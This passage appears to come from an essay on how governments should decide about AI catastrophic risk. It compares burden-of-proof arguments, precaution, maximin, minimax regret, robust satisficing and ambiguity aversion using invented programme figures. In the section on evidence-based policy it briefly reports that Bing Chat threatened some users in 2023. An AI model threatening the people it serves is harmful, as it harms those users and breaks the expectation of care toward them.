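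Most of Price's article is about what deserves attention, and attention also takes little to give. The editors worried that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments, and their participants were much more concerned about the present harms.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent investigation and spending on precautions are justified if there is a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive. But investigations and precautions can differ greatly in cost, so a 1 percent chance may justify one but not the other.

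### When governments restrict freedom

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry mainly about the harm a false alarm would do. In their essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would lose them because of a speculative danger, and the government would owe them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

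They apply this standard less strictly when less is at stake. For policies such as preparing for economic disruption, they say it matters less whether a forecast would satisfy every reasonable person. They therefore require less proof for less burdensome policies, much as the error-cost formula implies.

They still want governments to act, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Making software harder to hack, for instance, would be worthwhile just to protect against ordinary criminals. A commenter on the earlier essay asks whether governments should also make sure their policies would help if the risk were high. This is a fair challenge, because a policy that makes sense for a negligible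 risk may be far too weak for a large one.

The principle about freedom is also incomplete, because the people a dangerous model might hurt have not agreed to the risk either. Governments sometimes put the burden of proof on the company that creates a risk. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that regulators have seen many harmful medicines and no AI catastrophes, but that would be an argument about the quality of the evidence rather than about freedom.

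In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). How often a government used such a power would depend heavily on whether the government had to show that a model was dangerous or the company had to show that it was safe.

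Price and his opponents can both be partly right, because Price is mostly discussing attention while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing coercion. Suppose that each of three measures would prevent 100,000 deaths in expectation if a catastrophe were coming. The costs in this table are invented, and include other harms as bad as a death:

| Measure | Cost, in deaths or equivalent harm | Act if the probability is above |
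|---|---|---|
| Fund an investigation | 10 | 0.01 percent |
| Make developers publish their safety tests | 100 | 0.1 percent |
| Ban a type of model | 10,000 | 10 percent |

The government should fund the investigation and require publication, but not impose the ban, whether the probability is the superforecasters' 0.73 percent or the AI experts' 5 percent. But in practice, a ban would probably prevent more deaths than an investigation. If it prevented ten times as many, the threshold for a ban would fall to 1 percent, and the ban would be justified on the experts' forecast but not the superforecasters'.

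### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 the argument about standards of proof centred on the phrase "evidence-based AI policy". California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

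Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is skewed because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later cite in court. If a government waits for written evidence of danger before it acts, developers have one more reason not to produce any.

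Researchers also tend to study harms that are familiar and easy to measure. Casper and colleagues point out that Western work on fairness often concentrates on race and gender, while in India, caste, religion and 22 official languages also divide people. Demanding existing evidence can therefore lead people to discount present harms in places researchers have neglected, as well as catastrophes that have never happened.

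Their main historical example is tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of denial, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Green's "always" goes too far. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence that smoking was killing people. The tobacco comparison fits documented AI harms better than a possible AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, as saying that there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination. He said this years after Obermeyer and colleagues had measured racial bias in widely used health-care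 software.

In 2025 Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 other researchers published a fuller account of what they wanted, which has a lot in common with Casper and colleagues' proposals. Both groups cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies as examples of industries that exploit uncertainty. Bommasani's group wants policy to follow the evidence and also to help produce it. They think governments should encourage developers to test models before release, make them disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers who look for flaws.

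Casper and colleagues list 15 similar goals, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a required nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner. If a company has to register a model that turns out to be harmless, the company has only done some unnecessary paperwork.

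So both groups would ask for stronger evidence before a ban than before a reporting rule. They also seem close on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes prediction and analysis as well as observed harms. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes producing such evidence by extending the US government's exercise for terrorism insurers to the most severe AI risks.

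The two groups still disagree about how far to trust the existing evidence. Bommasani's group wants governments to favour interventions backed by good evidence, which could bring back the bias that worries Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 authors in 2024 had not disclosed ties to AI companies or other technology firms. The 2025 paper did list several authors' business ties.

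Several states have adopted the kind of process rules that both groups support. After the veto, Newsom commissioned the California report, and a new bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

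### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Reporting rules produce evidence, but people can still argue about whether it is strong enough to act on. An *if-then commitment* is meant to settle this before the evidence arrives. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea. A developer whose model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons could release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The commitment restricts no one unless a model gains this ability.

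Transformer's article argues that governments should make companies write such commitments and keep them, but should not yet dictate the contents, because nobody knows enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them. It also warns that a law could take another two years if legislators start only after a model has crossed the line.

The choice of test could determine whether a model is restricted. AI helped beginners far more with the computer problems in Zhang's study than with the laboratory tasks in Active Site's trial. A commitment triggered by results on the computer problems might therefore already restrict models that would remain unrestricted if the trigger were results on the laboratory tasks. Whoever chooses the test has to decide whether it would be worse to restrict a harmless model or to release a dangerous one.

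## Applying maximin, precaution and minimax regret

To compare programmes by expected value, an agency needs a probability of catastrophe, or at least a view on whether that probability exceeds the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify such a probability. If they are right, the agency might prefer a decision rule that works without one.

### Maximin in the running example

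Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores probabilities altogether. People who want to guard against an AI catastrophe often appeal to it, so one might expect it to favour Programme B. These are the deaths under each programme:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 4,000 | 800,004,000 |
| Programme B | 5,000 | 800,005,000 |

Catastrophe remains possible under both programmes, and A results in 1,000 fewer deaths from the documented harm, so maximin picks A. B's only benefit is to make the catastrophe less likely, which doesn't count under this rule. Maximin would still pick A if B cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to one in a billion, or if A saved one person instead of 1,000.

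Maximin supports preventing catastrophe only when some option removes the worst outcome completely. Suppose a worldwide ban on advanced AI would do that, but would lead to 100 million deaths from diseases that AI could have helped to cure. The worst outcome would be about 100 million deaths with the ban and 800 million without it, so a policymaker following maximin would choose the ban. Yet even if the catastrophe had a 5 percent probability, the ban would prevent only 40 million deaths in expectation, and it would cause two and a half times as many. The policymaker would still choose the ban if it caused almost 800 million deaths, however unlikely the catastrophe was.

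Now suppose enforcing the ban could start a nuclear war, and nobody knows whether the war would kill more people than the AI catastrophe. The agency can't tell which option has the least bad worst outcome, so maximin no longer gives an answer.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, makes the related criticism that maximin offers no guidance when no available policy rules out the worst outcome, such as the worst possible pandemic. The choice between A and B suggests a worse problem. Maximin does give an answer there, but the answer depends on a difference of 1,000 deaths in 800 million.

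### Gardiner's conditions

Defenders of maximin don't recommend it for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Gardiner would use maximin when:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
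2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

In Gardiner's example, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

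AI comes close to meeting the first condition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. But he thinks such complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually give at least a range. An agency wouldn't need maximin if it were sure that the whole range lay above the break-even probability.

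Phillips-Robins, like Molly Hickman, thinks that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. People who say they can't estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take it to work, so they must think the chance is very small. Sunstein answers this kind of argument by pointing out that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could work out probabilities from those choices, but nobody would conclude that the dogs had good estimates. Both points seem right. The agency has to act as if it had some probability in mind, but that doesn't make the probability reliable.

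The second condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because much more expensive energy would push people into poverty. He also expects eliminating AI's worst cases to sacrifice large gains in health, safety and income. If those gains are real, a ban on advanced AI fails this condition, but a rule that developers must publish their safety tests probably passes. Programme B fails because choosing it means giving up the 1,000 lives that Programme A would save, which the agency cares about.

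The third condition supports the cautious option only if that option avoids outcomes that people could hardly accept, such as eight hundred million deaths. B does not avoid such outcomes, and neither does a ban that could start a nuclear war.

The threat also seems realistic enough, since even the superforecasters gave it a 0.73 percent chance of happening by 2050. Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can decide which threats are realistic without using probabilities, and that an agency with probabilities might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. This objection is too strong, because an agency can be confident that a chance is above one in a million without knowing whether it is 1 percent or 5 percent.

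Gardiner's conditions therefore support maximin when a cheap measure would remove the danger entirely, and nobody seems to have such a measure for AI. If one existed, the choice would be easy without maximin, since, as Sunstein notes, people hardly need a special rule to decide to pay a dollar to avoid a disaster. He also points out that Gardiner applied the conditions to genetically modified crops, an example that now looks badly out of date.

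### Two arguments for regulating AI

Tokson calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that needs a maximin strategy. AI's future is uncertain, many experts think it could be catastrophic, and waiting for precise numbers could mean acting too late. On this view, a regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. Tokson described California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

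But maximin gives little reason to support SB 1047. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, which would have reduced the risk of catastrophe without removing it, so the worst outcome would have been about the same with or without the bill. Tokson could make a better argument, because he accepts that regulation could be wrong if officials judge that the lost benefits of AI outweigh the harms. SB 1047 might well have been justified by that kind of cost-benefit comparison, made with rough numbers.

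Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues start their case for an international duty to regulate AI with this principle, which they argue now extends beyond the environment. They also argue that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from dangers that private companies create.

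Many critics who say that precaution blocks useful technology rely on Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005), but Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophes. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows a large margin of safety against a potentially catastrophic risk when nobody can assign a probability to it. He asked only that regulators choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal, which is a weaker test than asking whether the goal is worth its cost.

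In 2024 Sunstein set narrower limits on maximin, asking regulators to consider first how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require banning the technology, which looks foolish if a country can easily afford to lose $10 million. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that are up to 90 percent likely. If it spends everything on eliminating one possible catastrophe, it will have nothing left for the hazards that will probably happen.

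Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. Druzin and colleagues can therefore fairly cite him in favour of precautions against AI, but Sunstein thinks the case for any particular precaution depends partly on its cost. A general duty to regulate doesn't settle whether a state should require safety tests or ban a type of model.

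Phillips-Robins would give cost-benefit analysis the main role, even for extreme risks. He imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of harming millions of people through a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maximin rules out the drug because of this worst case, even though the expected number of people harmed would be only 30 if the worst case harmed 3 million. The example doesn't count against Gardiner, who recommends maximin only when there are no reliable probabilities.

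Phillips-Robins doesn't fully trust the numbers either. Climate scientists estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. Depending on the shape of the probability curve, that estimate could mean almost no chance of more than six degrees, or a greater than 1 percent chance of more than ten. Because assumptions like this can change the analysis so much, he wants agencies to justify their choices in words as well. Programme B's supporters would then have to explain how it could stop a catastrophe, instead of relying on the 800 million deaths to make a tiny assumed effect look large.

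### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. Weak versions permit a government to act before scientists have established that a threat exists. For example, Druzin and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization ruling on asbestos, which held that a government setting health policy may rely on a minority scientific opinion if the source is qualified and respected. Strong versions require the government to act, or require a company to prove that its product is safe.

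Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to carry that burden of proof, but acknowledge that this reading doesn't yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. A government that wants to restrict AI therefore has reasonable legal support for the weak version, while the strong version is still mostly a proposal. The weak version would allow the agency to fund B but would give it no reason to prefer B to A.

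*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, disputes the view that versions of precaution form a scale. It argues that precaution is a collection of different practices, such as those in navigation, and that nobody can measure which are stronger.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a very strong version of the principle but applies it only to "ruin", meaning widespread and irreversible harm.

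Small risks add up when they are repeated. If each exposure to a danger carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, 10,000 exposures carry a 63 percent chance, and 50,000 make ruin almost certain. This matters for AI because companies keep releasing new models. If they released 100 powerful models a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the total risk over 25 years would be about 22 percent. But this assumes that people never learn to reduce the risk. If the risk were 1 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never reach 2 percent.

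The second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. Like maximin, this argument gives the agency no way to rank programmes A and B, because both leave some chance of ruin and so have infinite expected harm. Phillips-Robins also finds it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death for other things they value.

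This version may not even cover the catastrophe in the running example. Taleb and colleagues say that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial loss can recover. Programme B's catastrophe kills about a tenth of humanity, so by their definition it would count as ruin only if it could lead to something worse.

A simpler precautionary rule is to choose whichever option makes catastrophe less likely. This rule picks B, but it would also pick B if A saved a million people. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that one version of the rule conflicts with the very modest principle that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose two programmes leave the same chance of catastrophe, but if no catastrophe happens, the first has a 90 percent chance of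 saving 1,000 people and the second has a 10 percent chance. The first is better, but this version of the rule lets the agency choose either, because the choice depends only on the chance of catastrophe. A defender could use a different tie-breaker, but Stewart proves a similar result for a version without this feature.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes a more moderate approach that gives worse outcomes extra weight but doesn't let them decide everything. If the agency gave the catastrophe twice its ordinary weight, the break-even probability would fall from 1.25 to 0.625 percent, and the agency would choose B even at a probability of 1 percent. It would still choose A if A saved a million people.

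### Minimax regret

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it accounts for what the agency would give up with each choice. For each possible situation, the agency calculates how far each programme falls short of the best one available. It then picks the programme whose largest shortfall is smallest.

B falls short of the best option by 200 deaths if the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, and A falls short by 3,000 if it is 5 percent. B's largest shortfall is smaller, so B is the minimax regret choice.

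The agency can do slightly better if it can divide the budget and each programme's benefit is proportional to its funding. Each percentage point of the budget that goes to B adds 2 deaths to the shortfall at 1 percent, while each point that goes to A adds 30 at 5 percent. The two shortfalls are equal when about 94 percent of the money goes to B:

| | Shortfall at 1 percent | Shortfall at 5 percent | Largest shortfall |
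|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All to B | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| About 94 percent to B, the rest to A | 188 | 188 | 188 |

This looks more sensible than maximin, but the agency hasn't entirely avoided choosing a probability. If it can fund only A or only B, minimax regret gives the same answer as averaging the lowest and highest probabilities and comparing expected values. Here the average is 3 percent, which is above the break-even probability of 1.25 percent. If the agency instead considered anything from 0 to 2 percent possible, the average would be 1 percent and it would choose A. Whoever decides which forecasts are worth considering therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

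The agency could also calculate the shortfall for actual outcomes instead of probabilities. If B would have stopped the catastrophe, choosing A saves almost 800 million fewer lives than choosing B. If B would have made no difference, choosing B saves only 1,000 fewer lives than choosing A. Under minimax regret, the agency would therefore choose B however unlikely B is to work, which makes it vulnerable to Pascal's mugging again.

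Adding an option can also change the choice between the others. Suppose a third team proposes Programme C, which trains hospital staff to catch errors in today's AI software. It prevents 4,500 deaths if AI progress is slow, but none if progress is rapid, because hospitals will soon replace the software. With the 1 percent forecast for slow progress and the 5 percent forecast for rapid progress, the figures are:

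| | Deaths prevented at 1 percent | Deaths prevented at 5 percent | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Programme B | 800 | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| Programme C | 4,500 | 0 | 4,000 |

Minimax regret now picks A, although it picked B before anyone proposed C. If the third team withdrew its application, the agency would have to switch back to B. This violates a principle that Stewart describes as central to the theory of choice, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed. A is also the worst choice in expectation if slow and rapid progress are equally likely. It prevents 1,000 deaths, compared with 2,400 for B and 2,250 for C.

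### Choosing something good enough

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend another approach, *robust satisficing*. Instead of looking for the best programme, decision-makers decide what result would be good enough and then choose the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a computer-based method for making decisions in this way. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study that used it to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. The study's researchers tested the policies against 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate, and looked for one that never did much worse than the best. The combination did well if serious climate damage and certain economic complications were at least moderately likely.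 Planners can also use the results to improve their options. In an example from *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, planners of flood defences might use a first round of tests to devise a new arrangement of walls.

Which option is more robust for the agency depends on what counts as good enough. If the standard is 900 deaths prevented, A is more robust because it meets the standard at every probability of catastrophe, while B meets it only above about 1.1 percent. If the standard is 2,000 deaths prevented, B is more robust because it meets the standard when the probability is at least 2.5 percent, while A never does.

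Splitting the budget evenly may be better than either. It would prevent 900 deaths at 1 percent and 2,500 at 5 percent, so it meets the lower standard across the whole range and usually prevents more deaths than A.

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities. To say that B is good enough across most of the range from 1 to 5 percent, the agency has to measure the range somehow, and counting every part equally looks a lot like treating every part as equally likely. One possible reply, they suggest, is that if the evidence doesn't make any single probability correct, a share of the range isn't the probability of anything. But this reply fails when planners count possible futures instead of possible probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

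They also ask why an agency should prefer an option that is good enough in most cases to one that is best in most cases. They compare each probability estimate to a voter. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer the combined climate policy and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. If someone offers two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax wins with 40 percent. The split doesn't matter if people can vote for every policy they find acceptable. Similarly, an agency that looks for good-enough options won't reject B just because two teams have proposed slightly different versions of it.

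There is little evidence about how well robust satisficing works for long-term policy. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the RAND method dates from around 2000 and that the long-run results of decisions made with it aren't known yet.

### Resilience

The resilience position of Kapoor and colleagues has a similar appeal. They expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model is badly aligned or a criminal gets hold of one. They see alignment research as only one part of a broad portfolio.

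Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens summarises the essay's policy argument that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk, and that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI will make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The critic thinks AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. If so, ordinary resilience may not be enough, although this possibility doesn't show that drastic measures would work better.

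Suppose a resilience programme that protects hospitals from cyberattacks prevents 700 deaths from ordinary criminal attacks and lowers the probability of catastrophe by half as much as B does. It would then prevent 1,100 deaths if the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent and 2,700 if it is 5 percent. It does better than A in both cases and meets the standard of 900 deaths throughout. B would still prevent 1,300 more deaths at 5 percent, so an agency confident in the higher forecast should fund B.

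The programme looks good because of its effect on catastrophe, which is as much an assumption as B's. Protecting hospital computers might help if an AI system attacked them, but it would do little to stop someone using AI to make a biological virus. If the programme had no effect on catastrophe, it would prevent only the 700 deaths from ordinary attacks, and A would be the better choice.

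## Applying ambiguity aversion

Comparing the programmes by expected value gives Programme A no credit for its better evidence. Many people feel that firm evidence should count for something in itself. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. It is probably the best way to turn that feeling into a decision rule, though the rule sometimes favours Programme B.

### Ellsberg's urn

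The classic demonstration comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but the player isn't told how many are of each color. The player can win $100 by betting on the color of one ball drawn at random, and chooses first between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

People very often choose red the first time and "black or yellow" the second time. Those are the bets with known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. The choices look sensible, but no probabilities fit them:

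1. Someone who bets on red rather than black to win the same prize should think red more likely, so P(red) > P(black).
2. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" should think that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
3. Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first step.

The choices break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the others, so it shouldn't affect how anyone compares red with black. Savage built his theory of rational choice on this principle, yet Ellsberg reports that Savage was among the people who still wanted to break it after thinking their choices over.

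Neither maximin over outcomes nor minimax regret can explain the pattern, because the worst outcome of every bet is $0 and the possible regrets are the same in both pairs. Ellsberg's explanation is that people also respond to the quality of their information, including how reliable it is and how far different sources agree. He expected high ambiguity where people's expectations differ widely, as they do about AI catastrophe.

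### The least favourable probability

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits the common choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, call it the most popular model of its kind. The chooser keeps a whole set of probabilities and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst:

value of an option = the lowest E(P), for all P in C

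Here C is the set of probabilities that the chooser takes seriously, and E(P) is the option's expected value if P is correct. Statisticians call a starting probability a prior, so a convenient name is the worst-prior rule. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Expected winnings in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
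| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Under the rule, a bettor prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The bet on "black or yellow" has no ambiguity because the combined number of black and yellow balls is known.

Stewart counts this as a precautionary rule alongside maximin. Unlike maximin, though, it can reward a programme for making a catastrophe less likely.

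### Where the ambiguity lies

Suppose first that only the probability of catastrophe is ambiguous, somewhere between 1 and 5 percent, and that the agency wants to minimise total deaths. The least favourable probability is 5 percent whichever programme it funds. At that probability, B prevents 4,000 deaths and A prevents 1,000, so the agency funds B.

Now suppose B's effect is also ambiguous because nobody has tested it, and it could be from zero to double the assumed figure. In the worst case for B, the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent and B does nothing to reduce it. A still prevents 1,000 deaths, so the agency funds A.

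The agency might also apply the rule to the deaths it prevents instead of total deaths. If only the probability of catastrophe is ambiguous, the worst case for B is now a probability of 1 percent, because B prevents fewer deaths when catastrophe is less likely. B's minimum is 800 deaths prevented, so the agency again chooses A.

| What is ambiguous | What the agency counts | A at its worst | B at its worst | Choice |
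|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Total deaths | 40,004,000 deaths | 40,001,000 deaths | B |
| Probability of catastrophe and B's effect | Total deaths | 40,004,000 deaths | 40,005,000 deaths | A |
| Probability of catastrophe | Deaths it prevents | 1,000 prevented | 800 prevented | A |

Some people object to B because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe, but if they want to minimise total deaths, that uncertainty favours B under this rule. They would have a better case for A if they objected that B might not work.

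Under this rule, that second doubt counts very heavily against B. If B might do nothing, the agency would choose A even if A saved only one person and B might save 8,000. A known risk of failure counts for much less. If A's remedy had a known 50% chance of working, the agency would still choose A, because B's worst case is zero.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a smoother model in 2005, in which the worst case counts for more than the others but doesn't determine the choice alone. The chooser gives each possible probability a weight, works out the expected result under each, and averages those results using a function that values each further gain less than the one before.

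The square root is such a function. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is either 1 or 5 percent, B's effect is either zero or double, and the agency thinks all four combinations equally likely. B then prevents 0, 0, 1,600 or 8,000 deaths, an average of 2,400. The average of the square roots is 32.36, the square root of about 1,047, so the agency should value B as highly as a programme certain to prevent about 1,047 deaths. That makes B slightly better than A, but a slightly more cautious agency would choose A.

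### Risk aversion and the wish to make a difference

Some people who prefer A call themselves risk-averse, but the term can mean several things. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes ambiguity aversion from wanting to avoid the worst states of the world and from wanting one's own actions to do some good.

Rethink Priorities modeled the wish to avoid the worst using a theory by philosopher Lara Buchak. In this theory, a person who knows every probability exactly may still give bad outcomes extra weight. For example, someone might square the chance of reaching each better outcome, so that an 80 percent chance counts as 64 percent.

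Suppose the agency does this when the chance of catastrophe is known to be 1 percent. The 99 percent chance of avoiding it counts as 98.01 percent, and the one in a million that B adds to that chance counts as nearly two in a million. B is then worth as much as preventing 1,584 deaths for certain, so the agency prefers it to A, even though A has the higher expected value.

Buchak finds the same contrast in charitable giving. When two programmes are expected to do equal good, aversion to risk favours the one that insures against disaster, while aversion to ambiguity about what a donation achieves favours the one with a modest but certain benefit. A donor with both attitudes has to work out which is stronger.

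Risk aversion favours A if the donor cares about the risk of personally achieving nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this preference, and the matching ambiguity aversion, can't be pure benevolence, because a benevolent person wants the world to go well, whoever is responsible.

They illustrate the problem with two people who bet to save lives. The first urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Somebody will draw one ball from each urn. Each person chooses an urn to bet on. One person wins if the ball from their urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from theirs is red. A win saves 10 lives with the first urn and slightly more, say 11, with the second.

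If each thinks the chance of winning with the second urn could be as low as 40 percent, that urn offers only 4.4 expected lives in the worst case, compared with 5 for the first. Both therefore choose the first urn, exactly one wins, and 10 people live. If both had chosen the second urn, exactly one would still have won, and 11 people would have lived. Two agencies could make the same mistake if one's safeguard worked only under slow AI progress and the other's worked only under rapid progress.

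Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who keep such preferences after seeing the problem may want their own lives to be more meaningful. That desire is understandable in a donor, but it is a poor reason for an agency to let more people die. An official who has to report results every year may still feel a similar desire.

An agency that counts only its own results also has a reason to spread its money. Greaves and colleagues describe someone who can help the country only through good relations with whichever party wins an election, and so befriends both. Programmes B and C offer a similar hedge, because C, the hospital training programme, prevents 4,500 deaths if AI progress is slow and none if it is rapid. If benefits are proportional to funding, the agency could give B about 58 percent of the money and C the rest, and it would prevent about 2,340 deaths whether the probability of catastrophe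 was 1 or 5 percent. But an agency that applied the worst-prior rule to total deaths would give everything to B, since C does nothing in the worst case.

### Insurance and prevention

Economists have studied a similar choice that householders face between insurance, which makes a loss less painful, and *self-protection*, which makes it less likely. Storing food for use after a disaster is like insurance, while Programme B is self-protection.

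In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) used the smooth model to compare insurance with self-protection, assuming that only the probability of one bad outcome is ambiguous. Ambiguity aversion then makes people buy more insurance, but it makes them spend less on self-protection if the protection lowers every probability they consider possible by the same number of percentage points.

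The reason is easiest to see when there are only two outcomes, a loss and no loss. The most a person would pay for each unit of reduction in the probability of a loss is:

(u(w) − u(w − L)) ÷ (q × u′(w − L) + (1 − q) × u′(w))

Here w is the person's wealth, L is the loss, u is how much the person values a given amount of wealth, and u′ is the value of one extra dollar. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if the probability of a loss, q, were higher than its average. This doesn't change the numerator, which is the harm a loss would do, but it raises the denominator, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a house, and that loss now seems more likely. The person therefore pays less.

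The effect can be small. Suppose someone has $400,000, a fire would destroy $300,000 of it, and their utility u is the square root of their wealth. A device that cuts the chance of a fire by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $396 to them if the chance starts at 1 percent, and about $381 if it starts at 5 percent.

If the device instead removes a tenth of the chance, whatever that chance is, its value rises from about $396 to about $1,900. Alary and colleagues report that Arthur Snow found in 2011 that ambiguity aversion increases spending on this proportional kind of protection. Programme B is also proportional, since it removes one ten-thousandth of the probability. A safeguard that stopped one dangerous group in 10,000 would work this way, because it would stop more groups if there were more of them.

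If B instead lowered the probability of catastrophe by a fixed one in a million, it would prevent 800 deaths whether that probability started at 1 or 5 percent, and the agency would choose A under the worst-prior rule. The agency therefore needs to know how B's effect varies with the starting probability, as well as its average size.

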